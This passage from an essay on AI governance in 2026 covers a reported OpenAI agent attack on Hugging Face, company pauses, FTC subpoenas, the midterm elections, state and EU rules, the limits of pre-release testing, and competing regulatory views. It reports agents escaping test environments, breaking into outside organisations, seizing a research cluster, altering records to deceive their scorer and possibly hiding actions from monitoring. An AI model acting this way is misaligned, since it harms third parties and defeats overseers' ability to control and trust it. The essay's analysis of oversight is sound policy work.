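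No court or agency is publicly known to have ordered any of the pauses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. It sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later, by which time OpenAI had resumed training. However, Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. OpenAI may therefore have had regulators in mind all summer, and it also knew that hacking is a crime and that victims can sue.

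Reputation is harder to judge. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret. Outsiders cannot know whether it would have disclosed the attack otherwise. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This suggests that the company was somewhat willing to report incidents that the victims had missed, though by then it was under close public scrutiny.

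| Correction | Most likely prompt | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the tests in July | Security staff, after an alert | How much longer it would have taken without the announcement by Hugging Face |
| August pause | The July attack and the abilities of the next model | Whether safety, reputation or fear of the law weighed most |
| September pause | Another escape to the internet | Whether OpenAI would have paused without the summer's publicity |
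| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, according to press reports | How bad the results were, and how close OpenAI came to releasing it anyway |

The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic may produce answers to some of these questions. Each is more than 50 pages long, and the agency also wants senior executives to testify under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

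OpenAI's incident may also have led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. The dates fit that explanation but do not prove it.

### An election about many things

By the autumn, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to a poll reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

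In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans with platforms that included a hard line on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Elon Musk had spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race.

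People who voted for Democrats may have done so for reasons other than AI. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In Ohio, however, 55% called the issue a crucial or major factor. Both figures can be right, because a voter can consider several issues major but only one the most important. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that the election was mostly about the economy and President Trump.

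Campaign spending allows a rough test of whether AI policy decides elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes strict regulation. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Most Republicans backed by AI committees lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, while a Democrat backed by Leading the Future kept his seat. If AI policy had decided these races, Republicans who favoured safeguards should have done better than Republicans who opposed them. The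 candidates' party explains the results more simply, though there are too few races to be sure.

Large majorities of voters opposed having data centres built nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and the Cato Institute counts 21 successful local measures to restrict them in Ohio alone. Data centres are the part of AI that people can see. Voters can trace the noise to a building and block the next one, much as they can credit a president for a relief cheque. But restricting data centres in Ohio does little to stop an AI agent from escaping a test in California, and companies can build elsewhere. Google, for example, has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

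### Laws that arrive later

The new Congress may find it easier to learn about AI than to regulate it. Its committees can demand documents without the president's consent, and Senator Ed Markey has promised that the industry will receive many subpoenas. But President Trump opposes slowing AI down and can veto a bill, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

In September he and six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. News of the FTC's investigation came a day later (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

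States have gone further. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with sales of $40 billion a year takes in $3 million about every 40 minutes, so the reports will probably matter more than the fines. Alex Bores, who sponsored the Act, lost a primary election for Congress in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Other legislators could easily have concluded that regulating AI was dangerous for their careers, and may have concluded the opposite after the November results, but neither result is much evidence of whether the law works.

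The European Union can impose larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion for the same company. But the EU has postponed its rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and its rules for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. Delay can produce better rules if officials use the time to write clear technical standards. But companies will adopt many of these systems before the rules apply, and harm from unfair hiring emerges slowly and is hard for any one applicant to prove.

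### Feedback made on purpose

Slow harms and catastrophes produce little timely feedback by themselves, so people have to create it. Evaluations before release do this by giving a model difficult or tempting tasks and recording what it does. If the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra are right, OpenAI found a fault, traced it to the model and changed its plans before any customer could use the model, without needing an accident to reveal the fault.

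Tests become less informative as models improve. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Suppose a test includes only five tasks of that length and a model completes four. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Writing more long tasks would help, but each takes a lot of work, and they may soon be too easy for the next model.

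Tests also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, a tester who tries it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers use it a million times in total, the problem will occur about 100 times. Behaviour that nobody has thought of is even harder to test for.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The agents in July reasoned at length about their scorer and altered records to deceive it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass and still be dangerous. A test can also cause the harm it is meant to measure. The attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI was testing what its models could do, so a cautious developer has to contain its tests almost as carefully as its products.

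A developer that chooses its own tests, judges the results and loses money if it delays a release has good reason to be lenient with itself. Outsiders can help, but within limits. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out the following week, when the agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They say that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

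METR wants investigators to have much greater access, so that they can run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. British investigators had similar access when they put a whole Comet in a tank of water, and they did not depend on the manufacturer's permission. Access also matters after a repair. In October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

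Incident reports can share what one company learns with everyone else. They are less useful when the company does not know what has happened, because reporting deadlines usually start when it finds out. OpenAI told the public a day after it identified its agents, so a 72-hour deadline would have changed little. Its problem was that in May it could not understand what one of its teams had already seen. A law could help more by requiring developers to monitor their agents and to pass warnings to someone with the power to stop a test.

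The definition of an incident matters too. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack might qualify, though lawyers could dispute that, and many of the smaller near misses that regulators most need to count would not qualify.

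### Which premise each side disputes

Robin Hanson and the economist John Cochrane broadly accept the argument for markets, and rely most on its third premise, that feedback is weak in democracies. Hanson thinks governments adapt too slowly to steer firms well. Cochrane argues in *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024) that nobody foresaw what the printing press or the internet would do, and that officials who try to predict the effects of AI will do no better. He expects the industry to capture its regulators, and fears that rules about what AI may say will become censorship. He prefers competition and the rule of law.

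This is a strong case against detailed rules for harms nobody has seen yet. It is most persuasive about jobs, speech and politics, Cochrane's main subjects, because people can usually correct mistakes in those areas. Competition offers less protection against a catastrophe whose victims are not customers.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson shares this distrust of new statutes. He cites a Mississippi law that made social media companies check their users' ages. Bluesky, a small network, left the state because of it, while larger rivals could afford to comply. But Dickinson relies more on the courts, which already punish fraud and compensate people for harm. He therefore qualifies the fifth premise, that markets should control powerful technologies, by giving judges a large role. Victims still have to prove who harmed them, however, and Hugging Face had a good chance of doing so only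 because OpenAI came forward.

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, opposes broad regulation in advance but takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) responds to Ball that the risk lies in particular capabilities and the people who can use them, rather than in AI as a whole. Ball has said something similar about surveillance, where legal categories no longer match what AI can do with data that anyone can buy.

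Stout suggests that developers might check the identity of customers who want the most dangerous capabilities, as banks do, and that governments should write clear rules against specific kinds of misuse. He is wary of licensed verifiers like those in California's SB 813, because the companies they assess would pay them. He also wants defensive AI to spread widely. On this view, the fifth premise is roughly right except for a few capabilities.

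Narrow rules of this kind would have the advantage of leaving most developers and users alone. However, Stout wrote in May, before the July attack, which did not involve a customer. The agents were inside the company that made them, so no check on customers could have stopped them. A narrow rule would also have to cover how developers test and contain their own models.

For harms that are slow or fall on outsiders, Nielsen disputes the fourth premise, that feedback is stronger in markets. He thinks the market supplies much of the safety work that makes AI obedient and polite, because that work also makes products easier to sell. He doubts that this will be enough, since anyone who can copy a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. He compares AI to fire. Americans make their surroundings safer with building codes, alarms and better materials rather than trying to make matches safe.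 One estimate puts the cost of this protection above $300 billion a year.

The comparison is good, but fires are common, so engineers and insurers could learn from many thousands of them. Defences against a new kind of catastrophe would have to work without that experience. Nielsen admits that nobody has a complete programme. He also warns that monitoring, which most successful safety systems need, gives power to whoever does it.

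The argument's first premise is that control depends on correcting mistakes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, challenges the argument here because he doubts that developers can correct them at their present speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first of these measures, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it.

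A company might not slow down alone, even if doing so would reduce its losses from accidents. Suppose two equally good developers compete for a market that will be worth $100 billion to the winner. A six-month pause would save a developer an average of $5 billion in accident losses. But if its rival continued, the pause would also reduce its chance of winning from 50% to 30%, an average loss of $20 billion.

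| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | Gains $5 billion | Loses $15 billion |
| Developer continues | Gains $20 billion | No change |

Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would gain from a joint pause. Competition therefore puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic's policy is consistent with this. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

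An agreement would need some way to catch companies that cheat, which is one reason to have evaluators inside them. It might also break competition law, and it would favor the companies that are already ahead. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, noting that his company had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns. OpenAI's pauses also show that companies sometimes stop without an agreement, at least briefly after a serious scare.

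An investigator who studied the July attack fears there may not be many more warnings like it. The subtitle of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. If more capable agents get better at hiding what they do, their developers may see fewer near misses while the danger grows.

During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own systems rather than wait for another scare. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape from test environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it repaired these flaws before it resumed training. The company learned from the pause because it actively looked for problems. Developers would learn much less from a longer pause in which they merely stopped and watched each other.
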